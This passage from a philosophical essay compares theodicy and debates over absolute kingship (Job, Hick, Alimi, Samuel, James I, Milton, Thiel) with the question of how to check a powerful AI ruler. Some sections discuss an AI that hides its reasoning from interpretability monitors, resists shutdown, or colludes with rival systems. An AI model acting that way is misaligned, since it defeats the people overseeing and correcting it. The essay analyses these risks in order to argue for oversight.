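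Barta thinks the same probably holds for ability and goodness in an AI. He suggests that greater powers of surveillance might reduce freedom. An AI might also discover something that convinced it morality was an illusion, or become so powerful that it decided moral rules were only for equals. Since a single case of conflict would be enough, he wants those who think there is none to prove that an aligned superintelligence is possible before anyone is allowed to build one.

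The argument shows at most that no AI can be perfect in every respect at once, not how far short it would fall. Barta notes that no industrial process makes a completely pure material, but factories make plenty of materials that are pure enough to use. Developers could also accept an AI that knew less than it could, if knowing less made it better. The surveillance example is doubtful too, because an AI that could watch everyone might choose not to.

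But Barta is right that an AI would have limits, and this weakens any appeal to its hidden reasons. When God permits something terrible, a believer can rule out ignorance and weakness, so a hidden reason is the only explanation left. When an AI closes a hospital, it may have a reason nobody can see, but it may also have misread the data or run short of money, or it may not care about the patients.

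### Hick on why a good ruler might hold back

The philosopher John Hick proposed a specific reason for God to permit suffering. In *Evil and the God of Love* (1966), he argued that God created people immature, to become good through their own choices in a world with real dangers. Hick called this process soul-making, and thought that a character formed this way was more valuable than one God could have supplied ready-made. If the world prevented all harm, for example by turning knives to paper whenever someone tried to stab a person, nobody would need courage or kindness.

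Hick also thought that people could not develop freely if God's presence were overwhelming. In his view, God therefore keeps an "epistemic distance" by making a world in which his existence is not obvious, so people are free to believe in him or not. Hick's God avoids the kind of pressure that Meir Simcha saw in the story of Sinai.

An obvious objection is that suffering often crushes people instead of improving them, and that babies die before they can develop at all. Hick admitted that much suffering seems excessive. He replied that if suffering always did visible good, people would have no reason to pity or help those who suffer. He also believed that soul-making continues after death, so that everyone eventually benefits. Without that belief, his theory could not explain how a baby who dies benefits. The theory concerns human character, so it also does little to explain the fawn's suffering.

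### How much a good AI should decide

Hick was writing about God, so applying his theory to AI is an inference. Suppose an AI could plan a town's parks and roads, set its school timetable and settle disputes between neighbours better than the residents do. If it did all this, the residents would get better parks, but after a generation few of them would know how to run a meeting or compromise with someone they disliked. A good AI might therefore let the residents design a park themselves, even if the result was mediocre.

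The AI should hold back much less than Hick's God does, because it cannot compensate people in another life. The residents can learn from a bad park and build a better one. But if they built houses below a dam that was about to fail, the people who drowned would learn nothing. If they wanted to build there, the AI should at least warn them as forcefully as it could. Whether it may also stop them depends on its authority, which Hick's theory does not address. A reasonable rule would be for the AI to leave a decision to people when they would learn from making it and could recover from getting it wrong.

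John Hick argued that God keeps an "epistemic distance" from people because an overwhelming divine presence would leave them less free. An AI that influenced a town's decisions should be open about what it does, because residents can't object to influence that is hidden from them. But Hick's worry about overwhelming presence still applies. If the AI announced the best plan for a park at the start of a meeting, most residents would probably just vote for it. It could wait to give its opinion until they had argued about their own plans.

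An AI that held back would be hard to tell from one that was careless or indifferent. It could make this easier by publishing its rule in advance. If it had promised to stay out of planning decisions but to warn of any danger to life, a bad park would be no evidence against it, while a failure to mention the dam would be strong evidence. The residents would know what to expect, unlike the citizens who have no idea what a good ruler would do. But they would still depend on the AI's restraint if it could take the decisions back at any time.

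### Looking inside the ruler

In the Book of Job, even a blameless man never learns why he suffers, and nobody can examine God's mind to find out. Researchers can partly examine an AI's mind, because they can measure the activity inside a model and have had some success in interpreting it. They are still far from a complete account of how a model works, but developers could use these methods to build a monitor that looks for the reasons behind a model's decisions.

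Even an imperfect monitor could help the citizens whose hospital closed, if their ruler were an AI. The closure had reduced the chance that the ruler was good to 20%. Suppose a monitor would find a harmless reason for the decision 80% of the time if the AI was good and 20% of the time if it was bad. Finding one would raise the chance that the AI is good back to 50%.

The monitor helps only as long as a bad AI has trouble producing the same reading as a good one. Models can solve some problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves people less to check. Bostrom also warned, in a passage Danaher quotes, that a sufficiently intelligent AI might realise that people were watching its internal workings and adjust its thinking accordingly. If a bad AI could produce a harmless reading as often as a good one, the citizens would learn nothing from the reading and the chance would stay at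 20%.

The citizens could instead require an AI to give a reason that people can check before it closes a hospital. This rule would sometimes block a wise decision that nobody could verify, such as a closure that would have prevented an epidemic.

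## Job's complaint against a master he cannot contest

A rule that an AI must give checkable reasons before closing a hospital is useful only if somebody can stop an AI that breaks it. In the Book of Job, a man who has lost almost everything complains that nobody can stop God or even make him answer a question.

### A case with no court

Job is a rich and blameless man with ten children. *The Book of Job*, an introduction from the US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), describes the story as a literary work that probably dates from between the seventh and fifth centuries BC. In an early scene in heaven, "the satan" suggests that Job is pious only because God has made him prosperous, and God lets him test this. The USCCB notes describe this figure as an accuser in God's court who became the devil only in later tradition. In a single day Job loses his animals, most of his servants and all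 his children. Later he breaks out in painful sores, and nobody ever tells him about the test.

Three friends tell Job that God must be punishing him for something. Job knows he has done nothing to deserve his suffering, and in chapter 9 he considers taking God to court but sees that he would lose. In Sefaria's translation, he asks who could say to God, "What are You doing?" Even if he were in the right, he says, he could only plead with his judge for mercy, and he complains that "No arbiter is between us".

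Some translations have Job pleading with his "accuser" in that verse, which makes God both prosecutor and judge. Job's complaint does not depend on this word, because in either translation the judge has carried out the sentence before hearing the defence, and there is no higher court. Readers know that someone else made the accusation, but he acted with God's permission, so knowing this would not have helped Job.

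God eventually answers by describing the wonders of creation, without explaining why Job suffered. Job takes back what he said, although the verse is hard to translate and some scholars doubt that he repents. God then tells the friends that, unlike Job, they have not spoken rightly about him, and gives Job twice as much as he had before. A note in USCCB's *Job* points out that double was the biblical fine for damaging someone's property, and adds, "The Lord pays up!" But God alone, not a court, decided whether to pay and how much, and he did not bring Job's first ten children back to life.

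### Domination without cruelty

Toni Alimi argues in *Divine domination* (2025) that Job has found a problem for classical theism that is separate from the problem of evil:

1. God's relationship with human beings is one of domination.
2. Relationships of domination are unjust.
3. Therefore God's relationship with human beings is unjust.

Alimi takes his main definition from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who says that one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere in her choices at will and with impunity, whether or not he ever does. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, illustrates the idea with a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes. The horse is still not free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment. In the same way, a slave whose master never gives orders is still a slave, though he would count as free if people were unfree only when somebody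 interfered with them.

On this view, interference is not always domination. A tax interferes with everyone who pays it, but citizens have some control over it if they can challenge it and replace the government. Domination also comes in degrees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so a boss or a husband may dominate someone without having a slaveholder's total power.

Alimi uses three of Pettit's tests to identify domination. One is whether the weaker party can effectively contest what the stronger one does, and Job plainly cannot. Another is whether both sides know who the master is. God calls Job his slave, using a Hebrew word that English Bibles often translate as "servant", and the names Obadiah, Theodoulos and Abdullah all mean "slave of God". This is fairly weak evidence, because believers also call God their father, and parents who choose these names probably intend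 them as an honour.

The last test is whether the weaker party can look the stronger one in the eye without fear or flattery. Alimi quotes Augustine, who described humanity as living under God's whip and begging for mercy from the hand that beats it. When Job says at the end that his eye has seen God, he is withdrawing his complaint.

The two main remedies for domination are leaving and fighting back. Tens of thousands of enslaved Americans escaped on the Underground Railroad. In Haiti, slaves overthrew their masters between 1791 and 1803, and in Britain, reformers changed the law. Neither remedy works against a God who is everywhere, cannot be overthrown and has no superior. Alimi concludes that God dominates people more completely than any slaveholder could. He is not accusing God of cruelty, and his argument would be the same if Job had never suffered any loss.

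### Four replies

A believer might reply that human beings are like children, who cannot resist their parents and need someone to be in charge. Hadsell's comparison of God to a parent could support this. Alimi answers with a story about a slaveholder in the American South who finds an abandoned black girl and takes her into his household as a slave. He treats her gently, and any other life open to her would be worse, but the relationship is still unjust.

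Alimi thinks parents' power over children is acceptable only where laws or other institutions protect the children from abuse. Without such protection, even loving parents would dominate their children unjustly, so having a child would be "morally tragic" at best. He says the same about God's decision to create people, since no law could protect them from God.

The slave child differs from an ordinary child because her master will still own her when she grows up. Anca Gheaus, whose work Luck discusses, argues that parents should keep some power to dominate their children, though no more than necessary, because removing it altogether would sacrifice the intimacy and care that children need. If she is right, domination is sometimes justified. But her argument is about children, so a believer would have to show that adults need the same treatment from God.

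The second reply is that a perfectly good God would never abuse his power. On Pettit's view, God's goodness would not remove the domination, because only a check from outside protects the weaker party. Alimi also considers a stronger version of the reply, in which domination is wrong because it creates risk, and a God who cannot act badly creates no risk.

He answers that a good ruler may still act against someone's interests. He imagines living with his two young children, Jack and Diane, in a place without government. Diane seizes something that both children need and cannot share, and he takes it from her and gives it to Jack. He loves Diane, but he leaves her worse off. In a world where people's needs conflict, a good God might treat anyone this way.

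Alimi therefore thinks that two popular answers to the problem of evil make the problem of domination worse. One is that God allows suffering for the sake of greater goods. The other, skeptical theism, is that people should not expect to see what those goods are. Suppose a priest uses both to tell a grieving mother that her son's death served a purpose she cannot understand. The more convinced she is, the less she may blame God, but the less secure she is, because she has more reason to think that her daughter could die for a similar purpose and no way of telling whether or when.

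God's goodness also makes protest harder. Someone who is sure that God is perfectly good cannot honestly accuse him of injustice, whereas a tyrant's subjects can at least do that. The theologians Marilyn Adams and John Roth think God leaves room for protest and even blasphemy, and God's praise for the way Job spoke seems to support them. Alimi replies that such protest gives people no control over what God does.

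A third reply appeals to God's greatness. If scientists may give laboratory rats diseases and electric shocks because people have a higher status than rats, perhaps God may dominate people for the same reason. Alimi responds with an example using two species descended from human beings in H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*. He imagines the Eloi as noble and intelligent, and the Morlocks as brutish but able to recognise mistreatment and complain about it. He thinks it would be unjust for the Eloi to enslave the Morlocks, however superior the Eloi were.

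Finally, a believer could say that God is perfectly just, so the argument must have gone wrong somewhere. Alimi says that a classical theist who answers this way, and has no other way to show that God does not dominate people, must deny that domination is always unjust. That makes it harder to explain what is wrong with a kind slaveholder. He advises such theists to accept this conclusion but prepare for the problems it creates.

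### A ruler who cannot do wrong

Alimi writes that the relationship between God and human beings is "more unjust than slavery" unless something corrects it. Many readers will take this as a sign that one of his premises is false. Slaveholders wronged people by working them to exhaustion and selling their children, not only by holding power over them. A theist can say this and still condemn a slaveholder who is kind, because he treats another human being as property and may later become cruel.

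I think the theist's best reply is that a being who cannot do wrong does not dominate anyone, or at least not unjustly. A kind slaveholder may take to drink, or die and leave his slaves to a brutal nephew. Outside checks protect slaves against such changes. But classical theists hold that God's goodness cannot fail, so there would be no wrongdoing for an outside check to prevent.

Alimi could point out that God might still sacrifice Diane's interests to Jack's. But harming someone does not always wrong her. If Diane's father had good reason to give the scarce thing to Jack, she has lost something without suffering an injustice, as a person may when she loses a fair lawsuit. Her only remaining complaint is that she had no say in the decision.

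If domination is wrong only because power may be abused, the objection to domination does not apply to a God who cannot do wrong. It still applies if living entirely at another's mercy is wrong in itself. Job raises both concerns, because he thinks he is suffering unjustly and he also wants a hearing.

Alimi ends by suggesting that God could instead give people the power to block his interference, much as parents accept legal limits when they join a society. A theist who adopted this solution would have to explain who could use the power, how it would work and how God could still be sovereign. A promise from God would not be enough if Hobbes was right that someone who can release himself from an obligation is not bound by it. But theologians are working on the problem. *Reformed Theology and the Politics of Divine Authority* (2025) identifies a strand of Reformed Protestant thought that is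 "eager to weed domination out" of its theology.

### A friendly AI as a master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that even a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, who would be like the pets of a kind owner. Luck applies the same reasoning to God and finds no relevant difference, so anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should also hope that God does not exist.

Luck prefers to reject the assumption that people should want to be completely free. He imagines a future in which luxury has corrupted humanity, and people decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their comforts. Luck thinks it would clearly be better to have an AI that could overrule them and prevent the war than one that could never act against human interests and so would not stop them. He says people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as they can have while a good ruler can still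 step in when that is right.

The example shows that people sometimes need to be stopped, but not that whoever stops them should be beyond anyone's control. The police stop crimes and still answer to the courts. Luck's story rules out such an arrangement by making all of humanity corrupt. He also admits that he is not confident a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler.

The theist's best reply to Job is that God's goodness cannot fail, so an outside check on God would prevent nothing. An AI's goodness could fail, so this reply cannot justify leaving an AI without an outside check.

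### Rost's six requirements

Rost asks whether institutions could provide such checks on a superintelligence. The paper considers a favourable case, in which the AI has a limited job, such as verifying treaties, and at least tries to do it. Human governments keep all their other powers. They may suspend or dissolve the AI's role, which also lapses unless they periodically renew it. Rost sets six requirements for any such arrangement and illustrates each one with an existing institution:

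| Requirement | Existing example | Difficulty with a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: it has a defensible right to decide | A Wisconsin court let judges consult a secret risk-scoring program but not rely on it to determine sentences | Citizens may be unable to follow its reasons |
| Accountability: it must explain itself and face consequences | Central banks publish minutes and answer to legislators | Overseers may be unable to judge its explanations |
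| Corrigibility: people can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators served for at most six months | It may be able to resist |
| Non-domination: people can effectively contest its decisions | Courts, governments and a parliament check the European Commission | Its superior ability gives it power that nobody controls |
| Subsidiarity: it does only what lower bodies cannot | National parliaments can object to proposed EU laws | It does almost everything better, so its job keeps growing |
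| Resilience: society can cope if it fails | Governments added new layers of bank supervision after 2008 | Too much depends on one system |

Rost thinks technical research might solve the problems with accountability and corrigibility. The failures in legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience are structural, meaning they would arise however engineers built the AI. Better institutions might still repair the failures in subsidiarity and resilience. For example, independent courts could enforce the limits of the AI's job, and several AIs could share the work.

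Rost argues that legitimacy and non-domination need new theory. Better tools may help if people cannot follow an AI's reasoning because they lack the means to inspect it, but they will not help if the reasoning is beyond any human mind. Political philosophers have not explained how a government could justify itself to citizens who cannot understand its reasons, or what it would mean to contest the decisions of a ruler that outperforms its critics at everything. They have never needed to, because rulers and subjects have always had roughly similar minds.

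Rost also argues that checks which normally work separately would begin to fail together. Suppose that published minutes, questions from legislators and the power to replace officials each miss 20% of a central bank's serious abuses. If their failures are unrelated, only 0.8% of those abuses escape all three. But if all three depend on the same experts, and those experts cannot follow what an AI is doing, an abuse that escapes one check will probably escape the others. The combined failure rate could then be close to 20%, or higher if the AI was good at hiding things.

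One objection is that Rost's requirements come from democratic theory, so a ruler far cleverer than its subjects was bound to fail them. Rost replies that existing institutions vary in how well they meet the requirements, and that central banks, for instance, do fairly well on accountability. This defence is reasonable, but Rost also rejects any proposal that fails even one requirement, while admitting that no existing institution fully meets all six. By that standard the European Commission might fail too. Rost's distinction between failures that better institutions could repair and those they could not is more useful than the overall verdict.

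### Shutdown, exit and rival systems

Job could not stop God, leave his jurisdiction or appeal to an equal power. People might be able to do all three with an AI. Much of what follows is an inference from these writers' arguments.

Shutdown seems the simplest check on an AI, since people run the data centres. Rost distinguishes several reasons why an AI might allow it: it might accept correction willingly, its design might make resistance impossible, or it might not be capable enough to resist. Cincinnatus gave up power willingly. He became dictator of Rome in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. But he would have faced consequences if he had stayed on, and a superintelligence might not. On Pettit's view, an AI that merely chooses to accept shutdown is like a kind master. People control it only if it is unable to refuse, and nobody has shown how to guarantee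 that for an AI far more capable than they are.

People must also be able to use the switch without doing too much harm. Suppose an AI sets drug doses in every hospital in a country, and turning it off would kill 500 patients in the first week. The government would tolerate a lot from the AI before turning it off. If every hospital worked without the AI for one day a month, pharmacists would keep their skills and the threat of shutdown would be more believable. And if only the company that owns the AI can turn it off, patients depend on the company's goodwill instead of the AI's.

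People can escape an AI's rule, unlike God's, because a town can decline to use the AI. How much this protects the residents depends on what they can use instead. A woman who would have no pension if she left an AI-run scheme is not really free to leave. Leaving also does little to protect people from an AI whose work affects everyone. A country that withdrew from Rost's treaty-verifying system would still be affected by the system's decisions about its neighbours.

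Rival AI systems come closest to what Job wanted, an arbiter who could "lay his hand on us both". Classical theists believe that God can have no equal, but an AI could have one. Rost suggests that several superintelligent systems with different goals might check one another, although the paper analyses only a single system. The rivals might instead collude at people's expense. They might also make the same mistakes, especially if the same company trained them on the same data.

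A second AI that could give orders would be another master. It would be safer if the second AI could only block the first one's decisions, and if anyone affected could call on it. If the first AI proposed to close a hospital, a patient could ask the second to look for errors in the case for closure and point them out in terms people could check. If it found any, the hospital would stay open until the elected council decided. If both systems supported closure for reasons nobody could follow, the council would still need the power to keep the hospital open.

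## Israel's demand for a king

Job never chose to live under a ruler whom nobody could stop, but in the First Book of Samuel the people of Israel still ask for a king after the prophet Samuel warns them that they will regret it and find no way out. Jews and Christians later used the story to argue for and against absolute rule, in which no law, institution or subject can lawfully check the ruler.

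### What the elders asked for

Israel has no king when the prophet Samuel grows old and makes his sons judges. The sons take bribes, and in Sefaria's *Shmuel I.8* the elders ask Samuel for a king "to govern us like all other nations". The people later add that a king will lead them in battle. They sensibly want honest courts and a military commander, and they also want to be like their neighbours.

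Samuel is displeased and prays. God tells him to do as the people ask, since "it is Me they have rejected as their king", but to warn them first. Samuel says that a king will take their sons to drive his chariots and plough his fields, and their daughters to cook and bake. He will give their best vineyards and olive groves to his courtiers, and take their slaves, their donkeys and a tenth of their grain and flocks. The people themselves will become his slaves, and when they cry out, God will not answer. They still insist on a king, and God tells Samuel to appoint one.

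Samuel's warning applies even to a competent king. A king who fights battles needs chariots, weapons and soldiers, so much of what Samuel says the king will take follows from what the people have asked for. A king is also a poor remedy for corrupt judges, because kings usually repeat Samuel's mistake of giving power to their sons. The elders could complain to Samuel about his sons, but complaining to a king about a prince would be more dangerous.

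### A king under the law

God's anger is surprising because Moses has already given rules for having a king. In Deuteronomy 17, which Sefaria's *Monarchy* quotes, he expects the Israelites to want a king "as do all the nations about me". They may have one if God chooses him and he is an Israelite. The king may not collect many horses, many wives or much gold. He must write a copy of the law and read it every day of his life, so that he obeys it and does not think himself better than other Israelites.

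Moses does not say who should stop a king who breaks these rules. Copying out the law can only shape the king's character, and developers rely on something similar when they train an AI on a written code of conduct. The method did not work on Solomon, who was famous for his wisdom but broke the rules by keeping thousands of horses and seven hundred wives.

Kings' favorite New Testament passage was Romans 13, where Paul tells Christians to submit to their rulers. A seventeenth-century sermon, *A Treatise of Subiection to the Powers*, takes as its text his statement that "the Powers that be are ordained of God". Paul adds that rulers serve God by rewarding good conduct and punishing bad. Opponents of absolute kings replied that Paul was describing the purpose of rulers, and that a tyrant who punishes good people does not fulfill it.

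### The rabbis on duty and concession

In Sanhedrin 20b, the rabbis of the Talmud disagreed about whether Samuel's list describes a king's rights. My Jewish Learning's *Sanhedrin 20* reports that a rabbi also named Shmuel thought a king may do everything on it. Rav thought the prophet was only trying to frighten the people. The Hebrew allows both readings because *mishpat*, the word for the king's "practices", can also mean law.

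The other question was whether Israel had a duty to appoint a king. In Sefaria's *Samuel I, 8*, Rabbi Yehuda says God commanded the Israelites to do three things when they entered the land: appoint a king, destroy the nation of Amalek and build the Temple. Rabbi Nehorai says Moses spoke about a king only because he knew the people would complain, which makes kingship a concession. According to Hadran's *Sanhedrin 20*, Rabbi Eliezer thought the elders' request was proper but the common people spoiled it by wanting to be like other nations.

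Rabbi Yehuda thought Israel had a duty to appoint a king, but like Rav, he thought Samuel's list of what a king would take was only a threat. In his view, a nation may need a ruler, but the ruler has no right to take its sons and vineyards.

Later Jewish law followed Rabbi Yehuda in treating the appointment of a king as a duty, but some authorities still gave the people's consent a role. A commentary in Sefaria's *Pocket Beit Midrash* observes that some countries cannot tolerate a monarchy, while others without a king are like a ship without a captain. Because the wrong form of government can lead to deaths, the commentary holds that appointing a king becomes a duty only once the people want one.

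### James I on patience

James VI of Scotland, who later became James I of England, thought the story showed that subjects may never overthrow a king. In *The Trew Law of Free Monarchies* (1598), he argues that Samuel must have been preparing the people to be patient with bad kings, not trying to talk them out of having a king, because God had already told him to grant their request. In his view, when the people insisted, they accepted everything Samuel had warned them about and gave up for ever any right to take the power back.

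The first step is weak. A surgeon who has agreed to operate still explains the risks, partly so that the patient can change her mind. Even if the people did agree to put up with their king, it is hard to see how they could agree for their great-grandchildren.

James did not think a king acts justly when he seizes a vineyard. He wrote that kings exist for the sake of their people and must answer to God for how they treat them. His view therefore avoids an objection that the Scottish minister Samuel Rutherford later raised in *Question XVIII* of *Lex, Rex* (1644). The royalist William Barclay had held that Samuel's list describes a power that God gives to kings, and Rutherford replied that God would then have made tyranny lawful. James could agree that tyranny is unlawful, since he claimed only that subjects have no right to punish it.

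He allowed subjects to disobey a command that went directly against God, but not to fight back. They could flee, or pray with "sobbes and teares". He compared them to sons who may run from a father chasing them with a drawn sword, but may not strike him. He also pointed out that Nero was emperor when Paul told the Romans to obey, although Nero's persecution of Christians began several years after Paul wrote.

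James's best argument answers opponents who said that a king makes a contract with his people at his coronation, and that they may disobey him if he breaks it. James denied that there was any such contract. Even if there were, he argued, neither the king nor the people could judge whether he had broken it, just as neither side in an ordinary lawsuit may judge its own case. Only God is above both, he said, so the people must wait for God's verdict.

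The rule against judging one's own case also applies to the king. While everyone waits for God to judge, the king keeps his throne and keeps taking vineyards, so in practice he wins every dispute. James's argument therefore shows that king and people need an independent judge, rather than justifying the lack of one.

James also argued, correctly, that rebels cannot prove their cause is just by winning. But he traced the Scottish crown to Fergus, who came from Ireland with a large following and made himself king partly by force. By James's own reasoning, winning did not give Fergus a right to rule.

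### The double covenant

A French Protestant who called himself Junius Brutus had already offered a different account in *Vindiciae Contra Tyrannos* (1579). The book compares a king to a vassal, who holds land from a lord on conditions and forfeits it if he rebels. In this comparison God is the lord, and a king who breaks God's law loses his right to the kingdom, as Saul did when he disobeyed God's order to destroy the Amalekites.

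Brutus finds two covenants in the Bible's accounts of how kings took office. In one, the king and the people together promise God that they will serve him. In the other, the people promise the king that they will obey faithfully, and he promises to command justly.

Each covenant gives the people a reason to resist. They made the promise to God jointly with the king, so they share the punishment if he breaks it. Samuel warns them that they and their king will perish together. They therefore cannot let him lead the country into idolatry. In the other covenant, they promised to obey the king if he ruled justly, and a tyrant has not done so.

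James thought that God alone made Saul king. In *The Third Question*, a later part of the book, Brutus accepts that God chose Saul but points out that Samuel then called an assembly, where Saul became king "by the consent of all the people". They confirmed him again after his first victory. On this reading, Saul needed the people's agreement even though God had chosen him.

Brutus also said who should judge the king. He gave the right of armed resistance to magistrates and to the assembly that represented the people, but not to private individuals. The assembly represents one of the two sides, so it is not neutral. But it can hear evidence and vote, and a king who knows it might remove him has a reason to keep his promises.

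### Kingship as idolatry

Brutus accepted kings who kept the law, but by 1651 John Milton was arguing that there should be no kings at all. Liberty Fund's *Milton on the Right to Depose a Tyrant King* describes his earlier *The Tenure of Kings and Magistrates*, which a London collector acquired two weeks after the execution of Charles I in 1649. Its title declares it lawful to call "a Tyrant or wicked King" to account, which still left room for good kings.

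The political theorist Eric Nelson writes in *The Hebrew Republic* that until the seventeenth century, European writers generally accepted monarchies, aristocracies and republics as legitimate, though they disagreed about which was best. They reconciled Deuteronomy 17 with God's anger in 1 Samuel 8 by saying that the Israelites had asked for the wrong kind of king, or at the wrong time, or in the wrong way.

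Milton found another explanation in a midrash (rabbinic commentary) on Deuteronomy. It takes God's complaint to Samuel to mean literally that God was Israel's king, so the people deposed him by asking for a human one and committed idolatry by putting a man in his place. Milton concluded that monarchy was never a legitimate form of government. According to Nelson, Thomas Paine relied on the same reading in *Common Sense*, his January 1776 pamphlet against monarchy.

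Scholars have questioned parts of this history. A reviewer of *The Hebrew Republic* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls the book important but thinks that Christian scholars knew only elementary rabbinic texts. He suspects that their fantasies about ancient Israel influenced them more than the rabbis did. *Modern Times*, in The New Republic, notes that Jewish law treated having a king as obligatory, but that Christians could take whichever opinion they liked because they did not have to follow Jewish rules for settling such disputes.

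The reading is also hard to square with the rest of the Bible. If having a king is idolatry, it is strange that God grants one. Milton could reply, like Rabbi Nehorai, that God was making a concession. In Sefaria's *I Samuel.12.5*, Samuel still calls the request "a wicked thing" after Saul has become king. But God later chooses David and promises his family a lasting throne, which looks like much more than a concession.

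Another difficulty is that people in a republic also obey human beings. Middlebury's *The Biblical Argument Against Kings* reports Nelson's paraphrase of Milton, in which it is idolatrous to ask for a king who demands worship and "honors like those of a God". A prime minister who leaves office after losing an election does not demand this. The danger of idolatry therefore depends on how people treat a ruler, and they could treat an elected leader or a machine as a god.

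### Three arguments against an absolute ruler

These writers were arguing about kings, so applying their arguments to AI is an inference. They offer three separate reasons not to give any ruler absolute power.

Even a competent ruler takes from his subjects. Suppose a farming family harvests 100 sacks of grain a year, and raiders steal 25. If a king stops the raids and takes a tenth of the harvest, the family keeps 90 sacks instead of 75. Samuel's warning that a king will take a tenth is accurate, but the family should probably still accept a king. An AI that governed well would also need land, electricity and a great deal of information about people, and its services might be worth what it takes.

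If the king raises his share to 30 sacks, the family keeps only 70, which is less than the raiders left them. The king may be as competent as ever and have an excellent use for the grain, such as a new road, but he, rather than the family, decides what it is for. Being able to refuse when he asks for more matters more to the family than how much he takes at first.

**Handing over judgment is hard to reverse.** The practices Samuel lists make a king harder to remove. The king gives the best vineyards to his courtiers, who would lose them if he fell, and makes the farmers' sons officers in his army. An AI could acquire supporters in the same way without intending to. If it allocated government contracts, the companies that won them would oppose any attempt to replace it.

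James turned this practical difficulty into a legal rule that people who accept a king can never take their power back. A government that put an AI in charge should state in writing that people can take that power back. Like the city with its bridges, it should also keep people who can still do the work.

**No creature may hold God's place.** Milton found this argument in the midrash. Unlike the others, it would apply even to a ruler that took nothing from its people and could be dismissed at any time, if they gave it the kind of trust and obedience they owe only to God.

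The first two arguments work just as well for someone who doesn't believe in God, since they depend only on how rulers and their supporters behave. Paine could dislike kings for reasons other than his biblical argument. John Adams recalled that Paine laughed about that argument, said he had taken it from Milton, and expressed contempt for the Old Testament.

The third argument only partly works for an atheist, who thinks there is no God whose place a ruler could usurp. She may still hold that no ruler deserves unconditional obedience, because all rulers make mistakes. But this objection weakens as a ruler makes fewer mistakes, whereas a believer who accepts Milton's argument can object even to rule by a machine that never makes any.

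### Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist

Some people have made similar arguments about AI. A 2023 essay in the magazine *Palladium* opposed a single AI that controls everything. Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and the data company Palantir, is more afraid of a government that people set up to control AI.

Thiel has developed this view in lectures about the Antichrist, a figure in Christian tradition who deceives the world and rules it before Christ returns. He gave an early version in an October 2024 interview, Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*. He was puzzled by two old novels about the Antichrist, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, because neither explains convincingly why the world submits. Thiel thinks people today would submit out of fear. His argument runs roughly as follows:

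1. Nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI could destroy civilisation.
2. Frightened people will conclude that only a world government can prevent this. Thiel cites Bostrom, who has written that such dangers call for effective global governance.
3. To stop everyone from building a dangerous AI, that government would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere".
4. It would be "a power with no check", because there would be no other country to oppose it or to escape to.
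5. Such power would corrupt whoever held it.

Thiel therefore expects the Antichrist to talk constantly about Armageddon and to promise "peace and safety", a phrase from one of Paul's letters. The elders of Israel were frightened too. Samuel later reminds them that they demanded a king when they saw an enemy army approaching.

In lectures in San Francisco the next year, Thiel described Bostrom, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as "legionnaires of the Antichrist". Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) also reports that he sees the United States as the most likely centre of both a world state and resistance to one. He declined to offer a formula for preventing such a state. Tuddenham's *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (2026) reports that in a later series in Nashville,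 he accused Barack Obama and the pope of using public anxiety about AI to make themselves popular.

Several critics have pointed out that Thiel has a stake in the matter. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, writes that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him. Smiley (2026), in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, turns the accusation on Thiel, noting his extreme wealth, political influence and technology that helps governments watch their citizens. These are fair grounds for suspicion, but an argument can be sound even if it suits the person making it.

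Lichtenberg's more damaging criticism is that if people who want to regulate AI are serving the Antichrist, nobody can discuss with them in good faith whether a particular rule is any good. Most rules are also nothing like a world government. A law requiring outside audits of AI companies would check powerful companies, much as Brutus wanted assemblies to check kings, without requiring anyone to monitor keystrokes.

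Thiel's argument is much stronger against the power needed to stop AI completely. In the 2024 interview, he granted that the technology is dangerous and said people should worry about both Armageddon and the Antichrist. He gave the Antichrist priority because he thought hardly anyone was worried about it.

### The power needed to stop an AI

If governments banned building a superintelligence and set up an agency to enforce the ban, the agency would need inspectors to catch companies that cheat. It might also need to be stronger than a state's army to catch a state that cheats. An agency that could enforce the ban everywhere would have as much power as the king Samuel warned Israel about. It would take whatever it needed for its work, and governments would find it hard to abolish.

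Without the agency, someone might build the AI, and the same objections would apply to the AI or to the company that controlled it. An AI that kept the peace everywhere would also be an unchecked power that no one could escape. Thiel directs his argument at regulators, but it doesn't require the ruler to be a government. Having an AI enforce the ban wouldn't help either, since that AI would need the same powers as the agency.

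The critique of absolute rule therefore does not settle whether to have such an agency, but it is a reason to give the agency as little power as the job allows. The king in Deuteronomy 17 is a better model than the king Samuel describes, because he must obey a fixed law and may not acquire many horses. An agency on this model might inspect only the largest data centres, depend on its members for money and soldiers, and lose its powers after five years unless the members voted to renew them. National courts could hear complaints against it, providing the independent judge that James said was missing.

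A limited agency would probably miss some cheating. How much that matters depends on what it takes to build a dangerous AI. As long as building one requires an enormous data centre, inspectors can find the building without reading anyone's messages. If better methods made it possible with a few hundred ordinary computers, the agency would have to search many more places and would ask for more power. Its members would then have to decide whether they feared the AI more than the agency.

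## The Oven of Akhnai and machine rulings in Jewish law

James I told subjects with a grievance against their king to wait for God's verdict. In the Oven of Akhnai, one of the best-known stories in the Talmud, God gives a verdict in a dispute over halakha, or Jewish religious law, and the rabbis overrule it. Jewish writers have recently returned to the story while debating whether an AI could act as a posek, the person qualified to decide questions of halakha.

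### The rabbis and the heavenly voice

Posen Library's *Oven of Akhnai* gives the whole story from Bava Metzia 59b. Someone has cut a clay oven into rings and put sand between them. A complete oven can become ritually impure, but loose pieces cannot. Rabbi Eliezer declares the oven pure because he thinks the sand keeps the rings from forming a complete oven. The other rabbis think it still works as an oven and declare it impure.

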